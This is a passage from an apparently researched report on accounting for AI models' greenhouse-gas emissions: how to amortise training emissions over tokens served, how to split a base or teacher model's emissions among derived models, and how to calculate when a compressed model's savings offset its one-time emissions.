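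Mistral's assessment puts emissions at 20,400 tonnes of CO2e "as of January 2025, and after 18 months of usage". The company introduces this as the footprint of training, but the wording also includes use. The dates are puzzling because Mistral released the model in July 2024, six months before January 2025. The 18 months may be an assumed service life, or may cover use of earlier models.

For serving, the company reports 1.14 grams for a 400-token reply from its assistant, Le Chat, excluding the user's device. With a combined total and a figure for c, an outsider still can't work out T without knowing N. If all the use had been 400-token replies over 18 months, the published total would be consistent with very different models:

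| Replies per day | Serving | Implied training | Training per reply | Training's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 620 t | 19,780 t | 36 g | 97% |
| 10 million | 6,240 t | 14,160 t | 2.6 g | 69% |
| 30 million | 18,730 t | 1,670 t | 0.1 g | 8% |

The upper limit is about 33 million replies a day, which would leave nothing for training. Some users reach the model through other products, and reply lengths vary, so these numbers are only illustrative, but they show why T and N × c need separate figures.

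Mistral AI recommends three indicators for the industry: the absolute impact of training, the marginal impact of inference, and inference's share of the total (1 − f in the notation above). It suggests that the first two could be mandatory and the third optional. Anyone with all three can calculate N, because N = T × (1 − f) ÷ (f × c). Publishing the third along with the first two would disclose how much customers use the model, which may be why the company would leave it optional.

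### A default for companies that buy AI

A company that buys AI services usually doesn't know a model's training emissions or its lifetime token count. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* gives a default of 10,000 tonnes spread over 100 trillion tokens, or 0.1 kg per million tokens. For an unknown provider, the default is 0.5 kg per million tokens, which implies a lifetime of 20 trillion tokens if training emissions are the same.

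Both inputs are rough. The 10,000 tonnes is based on Meta's figure of 11,390 tonnes for three models, which excludes emissions from experiments. The volume comes from an estimate that assumes 100 million daily ChatGPT users, 500 tokens per query and two years of use. One query per user per day would give 37 trillion tokens, so the default volume corresponds to two or three queries per user per day.

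The framework applies these defaults to its hypothetical company with $100,000 of AI spending, called FinCo, which uses 13.2 billion input tokens and 4.4 billion output tokens a year. Its electricity comes to about 12,250 kWh, and the calculation gives:

| | Location-based | Market-based |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 3,450 kg | 1,730 kg |
| Hardware manufacture | 300 kg | 300 kg |
| Training | 1,760 kg | 1,760 kg |
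| Total | 5,510 kg | 3,790 kg |
| Training's share | 32% | 46% |

The published totals are slightly lower, at 5.4 and 3.7 tonnes, with training shares of 32% and 47%. The framework calls these shares of the operational total, but they are shares of the whole, including training. Training adds nearly half to the emissions from electricity and hardware alone on the location-based method. The top of the published range, 56%, matches the same 1.8 tonnes divided by 3.2 tonnes, the lowest total in the example, which uses Google's data on Gemini prompts.

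The shares depend mostly on N. Raising N from the default 10^14 tokens to 10^15 reduces training to 5% of FinCo's total, and lowering it to 10^13 increases training to 83%. The default looks low for a leading model. A single model that handled a tenth of Google's roughly 100 trillion tokens a day for a year would serve nearly 40 times the default, and its training would add about 1% to FinCo's total. Even if experiments and a larger final run raised T tenfold, training's share would be only about 11%.

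Training therefore probably makes up much less than 32% of the emissions account of a company that uses a popular commercial model. The framework acknowledges that training's share is modest for the most widely used models, and recommends that buyers press providers for inference data first. A company that runs a specialised model with few other users should ask for T, because training probably makes up a larger share of its account.

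### What the standards require

The GHG Protocol, which most companies use for emissions reports, has separate standards for companies and products. Under its Corporate Standard, a company counts emissions in the year they occur. A developer that trains a model in 2026 therefore reports all of T for 2026, even if the model stays in service until 2028. Bashir and colleagues point out that the Protocol does not prescribe any amortisation.

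For the customer, by contrast, purchased AI services fall under Scope 3, the category for emissions elsewhere in a company's supply chain. The Scope 3 Standard requires companies to count at least the "cradle-to-gate" emissions of purchased services, meaning all emissions up to the point where the customer receives the service. Llopis-Garcia (2026), in *Accounting for Purchased Artificial Intelligence Inference in Corporate Greenhouse Gas Inventories*, concludes that a figure covering only the electricity used to serve the model does not meet this minimum.

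Llopis-Garcia argues that spreading is compatible with the same standard's recommendation that companies report capital goods, such as buildings and machines, in full in the year they buy them. The argument is that the recommendation covers a company's own equipment, not how a supplier divides its equipment among the services it sells. This seems right, since a customer could otherwise never report a share of its supplier's servers. The standard does not set a lifetime for a model, so the customer still needs a forecast.

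The customers' shares also may not add up to the developer's own total, because no provider publishes how it allocates its emissions among customers. This will matter to more companies from 2027, when revised EU reporting standards will ask large companies, where applicable, to report emissions from purchased cloud and data-centre services as a sub-category of purchased goods and services.

ISO 14067, the international standard for product carbon footprints, and the GHG Protocol's Product Standard both express emissions per unit of product over its life cycle, which makes them the natural framework for a + c. ISO 14067 builds on ISO 14040 and 14044, so the modeller has to define the functional unit and the boundary and justify the assumptions about use. It has no category rules for AI models, so it gives no standard service life or method for updating the forecast. Mistral followed the Product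 Standard and ISO 14040 and 14044, and its combined total shows how much these standards leave to the modeller.

Software Carbon Intensity for AI (SCI for AI) takes another route. The Green Software Foundation, an industry association, extended an ISO standard for the emissions of software to cover AI systems. Green Software Foundation's *Software Carbon Intensity for AI and EU AI Act Environmental Compliance* (2026) gives the formula:

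score = (electricity × grid carbon intensity + share of hardware emissions) ÷ functional unit

According to the Green Software Foundation's *SCI for AI Specification Ratified*, providers should measure and disclose separate scores for building and operating a model, so that builders and users each see the emissions they can influence. The provider score covers data preparation, training, evaluation and integration, and providers choose whether to calculate it per arithmetic operation (FLOP), training token or model parameter. The consumer score covers operation and, for language models, is calculated per processed token. The formula excludes carbon offsets.

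The specification never divides training emissions by use, so it doesn't need a forecast of N. However, readers can't add the two scores together, because one is in grams per operation and the other in grams per token served. The provider score also gives little indication of the size of T. If two developers train on the same machines and one uses ten times as many operations, they get about the same score per operation, although one has emitted ten times as much. A reader who wants a or f needs the total number of operations as well as N. The Green Software Foundation ratified the specification in late 2025, and its *Measure AI's Carbon Footprint with Purpose* scheduled submission to ISO for the second quarter of 2026.

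### One figure or two lines

Accountants disagree about whether to include training emissions in the figure per request or per token. Llopis-Garcia includes them by dividing the disclosed emissions of the final training runs by the number of tokens the model serves over its lifetime (days in service times tokens per day), then adding the result to emissions from electricity, hardware and data-centre construction. For a mid-sized model on average world electricity, total emissions are 0.039 kg per million billed tokens.

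Llopis-Garcia keeps the rest of the development work out of that figure because a company's wider research, unlike a final run, does not belong to one model. The method reports all development on a separate line, calculated without N. If developers use 40 units of energy on development for every 100 on serving, the method adds 40% to each token's serving energy. This avoids the need to forecast N, but the ratio describes the whole sector, comes from spending rather than energy data, and varies nearly fourfold across published estimates. The method also attributes to today's users the energy used for research on models that do not yet exist.

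*Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* reports all training emissions on a separate line until the field agrees on conventions. Training is the most uncertain term in the account, and including it in the per-token figure would obscure the more certain ones. Publishing a combined number now might also make one amortisation method standard before anyone has settled which is best.

The two positions are similar in practice. The separate line is still 0.1 kg multiplied by the customer's tokens, so it depends on N just as much as a combined figure does, and the framework's totals for FinCo include it. The estimates differ far more than the layouts. The framework's default for training alone is more than twice Llopis-Garcia's figure for everything, largely because they assume different model sizes and lifetime use.

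For published accounts, a separate line for training emissions seems better than one combined figure, provided the developer prints a + c beside it and states T, N and the date of the forecast. Readers can add two lines themselves, but they can't separate a combined figure. A customer choosing how much to use a model needs c on its own, because the training has already happened. Printing a + c matters because people tend to quote a single number and can easily drop a separate line. A little-used model would then appear to have almost no training emissions, even when they were most of its total.

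Commercial secrecy is the main obstacle to publishing both the training emissions T and the training charge per token a, since together they reveal the model's lifetime token volume N. The framework would let a developer publish only a, without T or N. That is enough for a customer's report, though no one outside the company could check the charge or revise it when the model retires early. A developer deciding whether to train a model doesn't need a. It can compare T + N × c, where c is the emissions per token from running the model, with the emissions of the alternative at several values of N.

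## Dividing a teacher's or base model's emissions among the models made from it

Amortisation is simplest when one organisation trains a model and serves it until retiring it. Many models, however, are made from another organisation's model. A company may fine-tune an open model (the base model) by training it further on the company's own data, or distil another lab's model (the teacher) by training a new model (the student) to imitate it. Several products can then share one training run, and each product's account needs a rule for how much of that run's emissions to include. ISO (2020) uses the term allocation for dividing a process's inputs or outputs between the product under study and other products.

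### Counting a base model thousands of times, or never

Bashir and colleagues point out that if every company that deploys Llama 3 reports the model's full training emissions, the same emissions are counted thousands of times. The emissions go uncounted if every company leaves them for someone else to report. Meta estimates that training the Llama 3.1 family emitted 11,390 tonnes, so 1,000 companies that each reported the full amount would together report 11.4 million tonnes.

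Some overlap is normal, because a supplier's emissions also appear in its customers' Scope 3 accounts. A customer that buys a tenth of a factory's output reports roughly a tenth of the factory's emissions, but a company that uses Llama 3 can't calculate its share this way, because no one knows what fraction of the model's total use it accounts for.

ISO 14044 ranks the ways to handle a process shared by several products. The modeller should first try to avoid allocation, either by splitting the process into separate parts or by expanding the system to include the other products. If neither is possible, the modeller should divide the emissions according to a physical relationship or, failing that, another relationship such as economic value.

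Splitting the process into separate jobs lets each company account for the emissions of its own fine-tuning. The original training run can't be split this way, because a single calculation produced the weights that all the companies use.

Expanding the system can mean reporting all the products together, which avoids allocation entirely. A lab that owns a teacher and all its students can do this, but an open model's descendants belong to thousands of owners. Expanding the system can also mean subtracting the emissions of whatever the other products replace. Bashir and colleagues object that products built on a base model aren't substitutes for one another. To study a hospital's note-taking assistant, a modeller would have to guess what a bank's chatbot and a game studio's translation tool had replaced.

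For physical allocation, Bashir and colleagues would need each company's share of the model's total inference volume, which no one can observe for an open model. Under ISO 14044, a physical division should also reflect how a process's inputs and outputs change with the quantity of each product. Training emissions don't change when a company serves more tokens, so even with perfect token counts, dividing them by tokens is a convention about fairness.

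Economic allocation would divide training emissions in proportion to revenue, which companies won't disclose. It would also assign no emissions to a university that used the model heavily but earned nothing from it.

### Three proposed conventions

Bashir and colleagues look for a precedent in the GHG Protocol's guidance on joint ventures, which divides emissions by ownership share or assigns them to whoever controls the venture. Companies that download a model neither own nor control its training, so both approaches would probably assign all the training emissions to the trainer. A closer precedent is the inherited footprint, where a supplier publishes an emissions figure for its product and buyers copy it into their own accounts. Suppliers can share these figures through networks such as the car industry's Catena-X.

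They list three candidate conventions, none of which the field has adopted:

- Only the trainer reports training emissions, and other companies report their own fine-tuning and serving. This avoids double counting and needs no data from anyone else. However, the emissions disappear if the trainer publishes nothing, and deployers have no reason to prefer a base model that emitted less.
- The trainer publishes a factor per download or per API call (a request that a customer's software sends to the provider). A factor per call works like the amortised charge *a*. A factor per download is much cruder. If a model emitted 10,000 tonnes and people downloaded it 10 million times, each download would carry 1 kg, whether a student tried it once or a bank used it to serve a million customers.
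- Each deployer declares a fraction and explains its method. This suits companies with unusual uses, but nothing makes the fractions add up to 100%.

For a model sold through an API, the provider can count calls or tokens, so publishing an emissions factor per call or token seems best. For an open model, assigning all training emissions to the trainer looks safest, provided the trainer publishes the total. A deployer can then report that total beside its own emissions without adding the two.

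### The teacher share

Distillation raises the same question, usually with fewer parties. The teacher share is the fraction of the teacher's training emissions that a student's account includes. Suppose training a teacher emitted 1,000 tonnes. Distilling a student from it emits 20 tonnes, of which 5 come from running the teacher to produce training data and 15 from training the student. The student's one-time emissions then depend on the share:

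| Teacher share | What it assumes | Student's one-time emissions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The teacher exists only to make this student | 1,020 t |
| 1/K | K students share the teacher equally (here, four) | 270 t |
| 0 | The teacher is sunk: its emissions have occurred and this student doesn't change them | 20 t |

In their main translation experiments, Attieh and colleagues reused one trained teacher for several students and assigned each student a share of 1, meaning all of the teacher's emissions. This is reasonable for their question because a developer would deploy only one of the students. Adding the students' totals would count the teacher's emissions several times.

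In their tests with language models, Attieh and colleagues assign the student none of the teacher's training emissions because no one has published those emissions for the teachers, two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. This is a different reason from treating the emissions as sunk. The student also started as a pretrained Qwen3 model, so their accounting also omits the emissions from training that base model. They accept that real cases may lie between counting none and all of the teacher's emissions when a teacher serves several students, tasks or language pairs.

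The intermediate setting, 1/K, requires knowing K, the number of students made from the teacher. A lab knows how many it has made from its own teacher, but no one can count the students that others have made from an open model. When a lab makes a fifth student, each share falls from 250 tonnes to 200, and the four earlier accounts are out of date. Equal shares also assign the same emissions to a student that serves millions of people and one that a lab built for a test. They assign none to the teacher's own users, so 1/K suits only a teacher used only to make students.

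Recycling studies have a similar gap. According to *The ISO 14067 approach to open-loop recycling of paper products*, the ISO 14067 method leaves out how many times a fibre is reused, although that number is especially important for paper.

### The recycling argument

*Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use*, the framework published in August 2026 for companies that buy AI services, proposes a rule that doesn't require K. It treats distillation as open-loop recycling, in which an output of one product's life becomes an input to a different product. The student's account includes the emissions from running the teacher to generate training data, because that input is measurable, while the emissions from training the teacher stay in the teacher's account. The framework compares this to recycled aluminium, where the manufacturer counts the energy for reprocessing the metal but not the emissions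 of the original smelter. In the example above, the student would be assigned 20 tonnes, the same as with a teacher share of 0.

The aluminium industry has not settled the matter so neatly. The International Aluminium Institute's *How to Treat Scrap Flows in Carbon Footprint Calculations for Aluminium Products* (2025) works through an invented case with two plants. The first makes a tonne of product from new aluminium and sells 0.2 tonnes of offcuts. The second melts the offcuts with used scrap and some new metal to make another tonne of product. Members of the institute use three methods, which divide the same emissions differently:

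| Treatment of the offcuts | First product | Second product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| They carry no emissions (cut-off) | 12.50 t | 2.96 t | 15.46 t |
| They carry the emissions of the new metal they replace (substitution) | 10.56 t | 4.90 t | 15.46 t |
| They carry a share of the original metal's emissions (co-product) | 10.50 t | 4.96 t | 15.46 t |

The framework's rule for distillation matches the cut-off method. Either of the other two methods would raise the second product's emissions by about two-thirds. But the framework also describes distillation as a co-product problem, and the co-product method would assign the student part of the teacher's training emissions.

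The framework is better justified for used scrap, which comes from products that people have finished with. The industry agrees that this scrap carries no emissions in a cradle-to-gate figure, but typically does not treat it as emission-free over the full life cycle. A full life-cycle figure credits a product for the metal it will pass on, minus the scrap it took in. In the institute's example, using half a tonne of used scrap reduces the second product's credit by 4.8 tonnes.

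Other rules for recycled material also differ from the framework's. European Aluminium's *Aluminium recycling in LCA* (2013) reads ISO 14044 as allowing the closed-loop procedure, in which recycled metal replaces new metal, whenever recycling leaves the material's properties unchanged. The framework relies on the standard's open-loop provisions. The EU's method for product footprints makes the user of recycled material carry part of the original production. For a material made entirely from scrap and as good as new, the cradle-to-gate formula in GreenDelta's *Application of the Circular Footprint Formula in Product Environmental Footprint (PEF)* (2020) reduces to:

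emissions = A × recycling emissions + (1 − A) × primary production emissions

The factor A divides burdens and credits between the supplier and the user of the material. If A is 0.5, recycling emits 0.4 tonnes of CO2e per tonne of metal and primary production emits 10, each tonne of recycled metal is assigned 5.2 tonnes of CO2e. In distillation, 1 − A would correspond to the teacher share.

Precedent therefore doesn't settle the question, and the comparison with scrap is weak. Scrap is left over from making or using something else, whereas a lab runs a teacher on purpose to produce training data and can keep using it to serve users afterwards. That makes the teacher more like a machine in a factory. The framework itself calls a trained model a capital good, whose emissions should be spread over its lifetime output, and that output includes the text a teacher generates for a student. Yet by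 default the framework assigns 0.1 kg of training emissions to every million tokens a customer buys, while its recycling rule assigns none to a million tokens that train a student.

Treating both kinds of output alike gives a simple rule:

teacher share = computing the teacher does for the student ÷ all the computing it does after training

The three settings in the earlier table are special cases. The share is 1 if the teacher is used only to make one student, 1/K if it is used only to make K students with equal effort, and close to 0 if it also serves very many users. With the framework's defaults of 10,000 tonnes and 100 trillion lifetime tokens, a student trained on 100 billion of the teacher's tokens would carry 10 tonnes, or 0.1%. The drawback is that the teacher's owner again has to forecast its lifetime use.

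### What the recycling rule rewards

The framework lists encouraging distillation as an advantage of its rule, but the rule can encourage it too much. Suppose a lab trains the 1,000-tonne teacher, never releases it, and serves every user with the student. The rule assigns the student only 20 of the 1,020 tonnes and leaves the other 1,000 with a teacher that has no users. A developer can't cite this account as evidence that distillation reduced emissions, because the rule has already removed most of them from the student's total.

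According to a footnote in the framework, near-term accounts will probably undercount the training of frontier models, because providers don't disclose their failed runs and experiments, while the savings from distillation show up as lower training compute. Those undisclosed runs and experiments can be most of the total, as they were for Olmo 3. The teacher's account then leaves out much of its own development, and the student's account doesn't include the teacher.

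The rule avoids both double counting and omissions only if the teacher's owner reports all of the teacher's training emissions. The International Aluminium Institute warns against mixing methods for this reason. If the first plant uses the co-product method and the second uses the cut-off, the two products' footprints add up to 13.46 tonnes, and 2 tonnes go uncounted. Emissions would also go uncounted if a lab spread a teacher's training emissions over all the tokens the teacher generated, including those for students, and the students' developers counted none of those emissions.

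### Sunk carbon

A better argument for a teacher share of 0 applies to decisions but not to reports. *The Sunk Carbon Fallacy* (Bashir, Gohil and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper with the same lead author as the amortisation study, starts from the economic principle that a decision should consider only what it can still change.

Their example is a data centre with two processors, compared by grams of CO2 per unit of computing performance per year:

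| | Manufacture | Electricity | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older processor | 0.11 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Newer processor | 0.45 | 0.56 | 1.01 |

A scheduler that ranks processors by the sum sends the job to the older one. But the data centre already owns both, so their combined manufacturing emissions of 0.56 are the same whichever it uses. Running the job on the older processor brings the total to 1.39, which is 24% more than the 1.12 on the newer one.

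Bashir, Gohil and colleagues studied 740 servers at an MIT data centre. Assigning jobs by ranking the servers on the sum of their operating and manufacturing emissions raised total emissions by up to nearly 30%, depending on how busy the data centre was. They say the increase would be at least 15% at the 40 to 80% load in their job records. That is too strong, because with one of their two ways of spreading manufacturing emissions, the increase is at most 5% once load passes 78%. They recommend counting manufacturing emissions when choosing replacement servers but not when assigning jobs.

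The same distinction applies to a teacher. One distillation can have a different teacher share for each purpose:

| Purpose | Teacher share | Emissions to count |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to distil from a teacher that already exists | 0 | 20 t |
| Deciding whether to train a teacher only to make this student | 1 | 1,020 t |
| Deciding whether to train a teacher to make four students | Not needed | 1,080 t for the whole plan |
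| Reporting one student's footprint when the teacher only made four | 1/4 | 270 t |

Using the reporting share for a decision can lead to higher emissions. Suppose the teacher exists and the student would save 100 tonnes in serving. Distilling it reduces emissions by 80 tonnes overall, but a lab that charged the student 270 tonnes would reject it. (The algebra of the teacher share in a break-even follows from the same reasoning.)

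The opposite mistake is to treat a teacher's emissions as sunk before anyone has trained it. A lab that plans a teacher and its students together can still avoid the teacher's 1,000 tonnes, so they belong in the decision. If the lab leaves them out because they will be sunk by the time it decides on each student, it never counts them in any decision.

A share of 0 is also harder to justify for a lab that distils routinely. A company that makes one student from a downloaded model has almost no influence on whether anyone trains another teacher, but a lab that trains a new teacher every few months to refresh its small models does, and the emissions from training its next teacher haven't occurred yet.

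Developers can serve both purposes by publishing separate figures for the emissions from training the teacher, running it for the student and training the student, along with any share they have applied. Readers can then change the share without reconstructing the account.

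## Calculating the break-even volume of a compressed model

The break-even volume, X*, is the number of tokens at which a compressed model's savings equal the extra one-time emissions of making it. It depends on six quantities:

- D, the one-time emissions of compression, including running the teacher, training the student, testing and failed attempts;
- T, the emissions from training the teacher;
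- s and r, the shares of T that the account assigns to the compressed model and to the reference model (the alternative it would replace);
- c_ref and c_small, the emissions per token of serving the reference model and the compressed model.

After X tokens, the two totals are:

reference = r × T + c_ref × X

compressed = s × T + D + c_small × X

Setting them equal and solving for X gives:

X* = (D + (s − r) × T) ÷ (c_ref − c_small)

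The compressed model emits less in total than the reference only when use exceeds X*. If it does not emit less per token, no amount of use will offset D.

### When the teacher's emissions cancel

If both options carry the same share of the teacher's training emissions, s − r is zero and T drops out:

X* = D ÷ (c_ref − c_small)

The result is the same whether the shared value is 0, 0.25 or 1. This is the right formula for a developer who already has a large model and is choosing between serving it as is and compressing it.

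Unequal shares can give absurd results. Take the earlier teacher, which emitted 1,000 tonnes in training, and its student, which emitted 20 tonnes in distillation. Suppose the student saves 0.2 kg per million tokens:

| Student's share (s) | Teacher's share (r) | Extra one-time emissions | X* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20 t | 100 billion tokens |
| 0 | 0 | 20 t | 100 billion tokens |
| 1/4 | 1 | −730 t | −3.65 trillion tokens |
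| 0 | 1 | −980 t | −4.9 trillion tokens |
| 1 | 0 | 1,020 t | 5.1 trillion tokens |

A negative volume appears to mean that the student has lower total emissions than the teacher before it serves a single token. In the third and fourth rows, the volume is negative only because the calculation counts all of the teacher's training emissions for the teacher and few or none of them for the student, even though the student could not exist without that training run.

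The last row is correct for a lab that would train a new teacher only to make this student and would otherwise keep serving a model it already has. The two shares should differ only when the choice between the options affects whether anyone trains the teacher.

Attieh and colleagues write that reusing one teacher for several students would alter break-even volumes. When a student is compared with its teacher, this is true only if the two are assigned different shares of the teacher's one-time emissions.

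### A worked example

Energy is the easiest place to start because developers can measure it directly. In *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs*, a study of the energy used in distillation, Lambert and Luccioni (2026) calculate the break-even volume by multiplying the extra training energy in kilowatt-hours by 3.6 million, the number of joules in a kilowatt-hour, and dividing by the joules saved per token.

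Suppose compression uses 500 kWh and cuts the energy per token from 0.6 to 0.2 joules.

- Compression: 500 × 3.6 million = 1.8 billion joules.
- Saving: 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 joules per token.
- X* = 1.8 billion ÷ 0.4 = 4.5 billion tokens.

If the operator serves both models in large batches, the energy per token falls to a tenth, or 0.06 joules for the original model and 0.02 for the compressed one. The compressed model still uses a third as much energy as the original, but it now saves only 0.04 joules per token. Compression still takes 500 kWh, so X* rises to 45 billion tokens. Knowing that a model is "three times more efficient" is therefore not enough to calculate its break-even volume.

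Batching may also reduce one model's energy use more than the other's. If it cut the large model's energy tenfold and the compressed model's only fivefold, the saving from compression would be 0.02 joules and X* would be 90 billion.

If compression and serving use the same grid and the same data centre, the emission factors cancel, and the break-even volume for electricity emissions is the same as for energy. Otherwise, compression and serving each need their own emission factor. Suppose the developer compresses the model on a grid at 30 grams per kWh and serves it, without batching, on a grid at 400. These values are realistic. Attieh and colleagues used 33 grams for Finland, and *Toward a Time-Aware Assessment Framework for the Carbon Cost of AI-Enabled Decarbonization* (2026) uses 400 for PJM, a grid in the eastern United States.

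- Compression: 500 kWh × 30 g = 15 kg.
- Saving: 0.4 joules per token is 0.11 kWh per million tokens, or 44 grams.
- X* = 15 kg ÷ 0.044 kg per million = about 340 million tokens.

With the two grids swapped, X* would be 60 billion tokens, almost 180 times as many for exactly the same energy use.

The break-even volume X* also depends on how heavily the GPUs are assumed to be used, because this determines the manufacturing emissions assigned to each hour of use. Attieh and colleagues assume that GPUs are active 80% of the time in training and distillation but 20% in serving. With their figures of 150 kg per GPU and a five-year life, manufacturing accounts for 4.3 grams per hour of distillation and 17.1 grams per hour of serving. On their grid, electricity for a GPU drawing 300 watts adds about 12 grams an hour. If serving GPUs were also active 80% of the time, each hour of serving that the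 student avoids would save about 17 grams instead of 29, and X* would be nearly 1.8 times higher. The 20% figure is plausible for a service with little traffic but low for a busy one. Their sensitivity analysis varies it when calculating the emissions of producing the models, but not when calculating the break-even volume.

### Choosing the reference

The reference should be what the developer would do without the compressed model. The table compares the same compressed model (500 kWh to make, 0.2 joules per token) with different reference models, and assumes that every model does the job well enough. If the developer would have to train the reference model, its training energy is subtracted from the 500 kWh.

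| Alternative | Energy to make it | Energy per token | X* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep serving the teacher | 0 | 0.6 J | 4.5 billion |
| Train a medium-sized model directly | 200 kWh | 0.3 J | 10.8 billion |
| Use a small model that already exists | 0 | 0.25 J | 36 billion |
| Train a model of the same small size directly | 200 kWh | 0.2 J | None |
| Offer no service | 0 | 0 | None |

Developers usually compare a compressed model with its teacher, the baseline that gives the lowest break-even volume in this table. Anyone who would otherwise have used an existing small model needs eight times as much traffic to break even.

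Two models of the same size and design use the same energy per token, so the denominator of the formula is zero. If their answers are equally long, their total energy use differs by 300 kWh at every volume. As with the translation models discussed earlier, distillation is worthwhile only if it improves quality by enough to justify the extra energy.

Distillation can also repay its energy through reuse. Lambert and Luccioni found that students trained on a teacher's outputs needed fewer training steps than students trained directly. Several students can share one set of outputs, so the teacher's work pays off after a certain number of students:

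N* = energy for the teacher's outputs ÷ (energy to train one student directly − energy to train one on the outputs)

This break-even counts students, not tokens, and it matters mainly to research teams that train many variants.

If the teacher already serves the task, "doing nothing" means keeping it, as in the first row. If no model serves the task, doing nothing produces no emissions, so a compressed model adds emissions at every volume. It may still be worth building, but the developer can't count it as an emissions saving.

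### Equal quality for the task

The formula has no term for quality, so it will favour a model that uses little energy but performs badly. Lambert and Luccioni fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight model directly, using 19.5 kWh, and distilled a 1-billion-weight student, using 16.9 kWh. The student also used less energy per token, at 0.27 joules against 0.68. Its break-even volume is therefore about −23 million tokens, and here the negative sign does mean that the student uses less energy at any volume. But on average over five benchmarks, the student achieved 70% of the teacher's score and the larger model 90%. Lambert and Luccioni found no case in which a distilled student matched a larger directly trained model, so they give the formula but no break-even volume in tokens.

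The developer should judge a compressed model by its quality on the intended task, not on general benchmarks. A student that is worse than its teacher at mathematics may be just as good at sorting customer emails. The developer should set a minimum standard before compressing the model and calculate X* only for the models that meet it. Otherwise the comparison tends to favor the smallest student. Attieh and colleagues found that their smallest translation student usually broke even first but also had the most limited quality.

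A weaker student can still be useful if the operator sends its failures to the teacher. In the worked example, suppose the teacher redoes a fifth of the student's answers. Each token then takes 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.32 joules, the saving falls to 0.28, and X* rises from 4.5 to 6.4 billion. If the teacher redid two-thirds of the answers, the saving would be zero. This assumes that the operator can spot bad answers without using much energy.

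### Small differences, large errors

X* depends on the difference between two measurements, and a small error in each can be a large error in the difference. Suppose each measurement of energy per token could be 5% too high or too low:

| Large model | Compressed model | Saving | X* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 J | 0.2 J | 0.36 to 0.44 J | 4.1 to 5.0 billion |
| 0.6 J | 0.55 J | −0.01 to 0.11 J | 17 billion to never |

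In the first row, the 5% errors produce an error of about 10% in X*. In the second, the measured values give X* = 36 billion, but the compressed model may save nothing. Light compression changes the energy per token only slightly, so it needs much more careful measurement than heavy compression.

Lambert and Luccioni's reuse formula has the same weakness. For their smallest student, the teacher's work took 11.0 kWh, direct training took 6.3 kWh and training on the teacher's outputs took 5.2 kWh. Each student trained on the teacher's outputs therefore saves 1.1 kWh, and it takes 10 students to offset the teacher's work. If both training figures were off by 5% in opposite directions, the break-even volume could be anywhere from 7 to 21. Their published threshold of about 23 for the largest student trained on teacher-written text looks like a misprint for "2–3", since their energy figures give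 2.4.

Only errors that differ between the two models grow this way. If a power sensor reads 5% high for both models, the calculated saving is 5% too high and X* is about 5% too low. Developers should therefore measure both models on the same machine, with the same software and workload, and repeat the runs.

The boundary also has to be the same for compression and serving. If the 500 kWh covered the whole data centre, but the 0.4 joules covered only the GPUs and the rest of the data centre added 70% to their energy use, the calculated X* would be 4.5 billion instead of the correct 2.6 billion.

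A range for X* is better than a single number. The developer can calculate it from the lowest and highest plausible values of D and of the saving, at the batch sizes the service will use. If the saving could be zero, the range has no upper limit, and the report should state that. An average with a symmetrical margin of error would be misleading, because X* can rise without limit but cannot fall nearly as far.

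The developer then compares the range of X* with a range of traffic forecasts. Compression is worthwhile if even the lowest forecast is above the highest X*, and not worthwhile if the highest forecast is below the lowest X*. If the ranges overlap, the developer can serve the large model for a while and measure its use. In the worked example, waiting three months at 10 million tokens a day would forgo about 100 kWh of savings, while compressing the model would waste 500 kWh if the traffic never came.

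### Whether the model lasts long enough

Dividing X* by daily traffic gives the time to break even. In the worked example, at 10 million tokens a day, this is 450 days without batching and more than 12 years with it.

Few commercial models last that long. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, tracked model versions on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to many companies' models. Model developers typically stopped serving a version after 16 months, or about 490 days. The compressed model in the example would break even only a few weeks before then.

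The same study found that a leading version's share of revenue halved within 12 weeks. Its traffic did not necessarily halve, because the market grew so fast that a typical leading version still on sale after a year earned about as much as it had near its launch. In programming, a leading version's share of tokens halved in about nine weeks, but in translation it did not fall. A student made for translation may therefore have longer to offset the emissions from making it than one made for writing code.

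If the saving per token shrinks over time, a compressed model may never break even. In the earlier example, the compressed model saved 200 kg in its first year and half as much each year after that as in the year before. Its total savings stay below 400 kg, so compression that emitted 500 kg would never break even.

### Rebound: when savings raise the total

The formula assumes that both models would serve the same number of tokens. But a compressed model is cheaper to run and often faster, so people may use it more. Economists call this a rebound effect, or Jevons' paradox if use grows so much that total consumption rises. William Stanley Jevons observed in the 1860s that Britain burned more coal as its steam engines became more efficient.

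Compression lowers total emissions only if:

new volume < (c_ref × old volume − D) ÷ c_small

Suppose the large model in the worked example, without batching, would have served 10 billion tokens and used 1,667 kWh. With the compressed model, the total depends on how much use grows:

| Tokens served | Serving | Compression | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 556 kWh | 500 kWh | 1,056 kWh |
| 21 billion | 1,167 kWh | 500 kWh | 1,667 kWh |
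| 30 billion | 1,667 kWh | 500 kWh | 2,167 kWh |

Compression saves energy as long as the number of tokens served grows less than 2.1-fold. For a model with far more traffic, the 500 kWh used for compression is negligible and the limit approaches threefold, the ratio of the two models' energy per token. At 30 billion tokens, energy use has risen by 500 kWh, but the break-even formula gives a saving of 2,833 kWh because it assumes that the large model would have served all 30 billion.

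Price elasticity is the percentage by which demand rises when the price falls by 1%. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026), a paper on cryptocurrency mining, states the standard result that total energy consumption falls if elasticity is below one and rises if it is above one. This assumes that the price falls in proportion to energy use, but it may fall less because electricity is only part of the cost of running a model. If compression cut energy per token to a third but only halved the price, demand would have to triple to cancel the energy saving, which requires an elasticity of about 1.6.

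Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, estimated elasticities of 1.08 and 1.11 from price differences between companies that serve the same open model on OpenRouter. These figures are probably too high for total demand, because they include customers who moved to a cheaper provider. Demirer and colleagues conclude that Jevons' paradox is unlikely in the short run, but leave the long run open because companies take time to find new uses for cheaper models.

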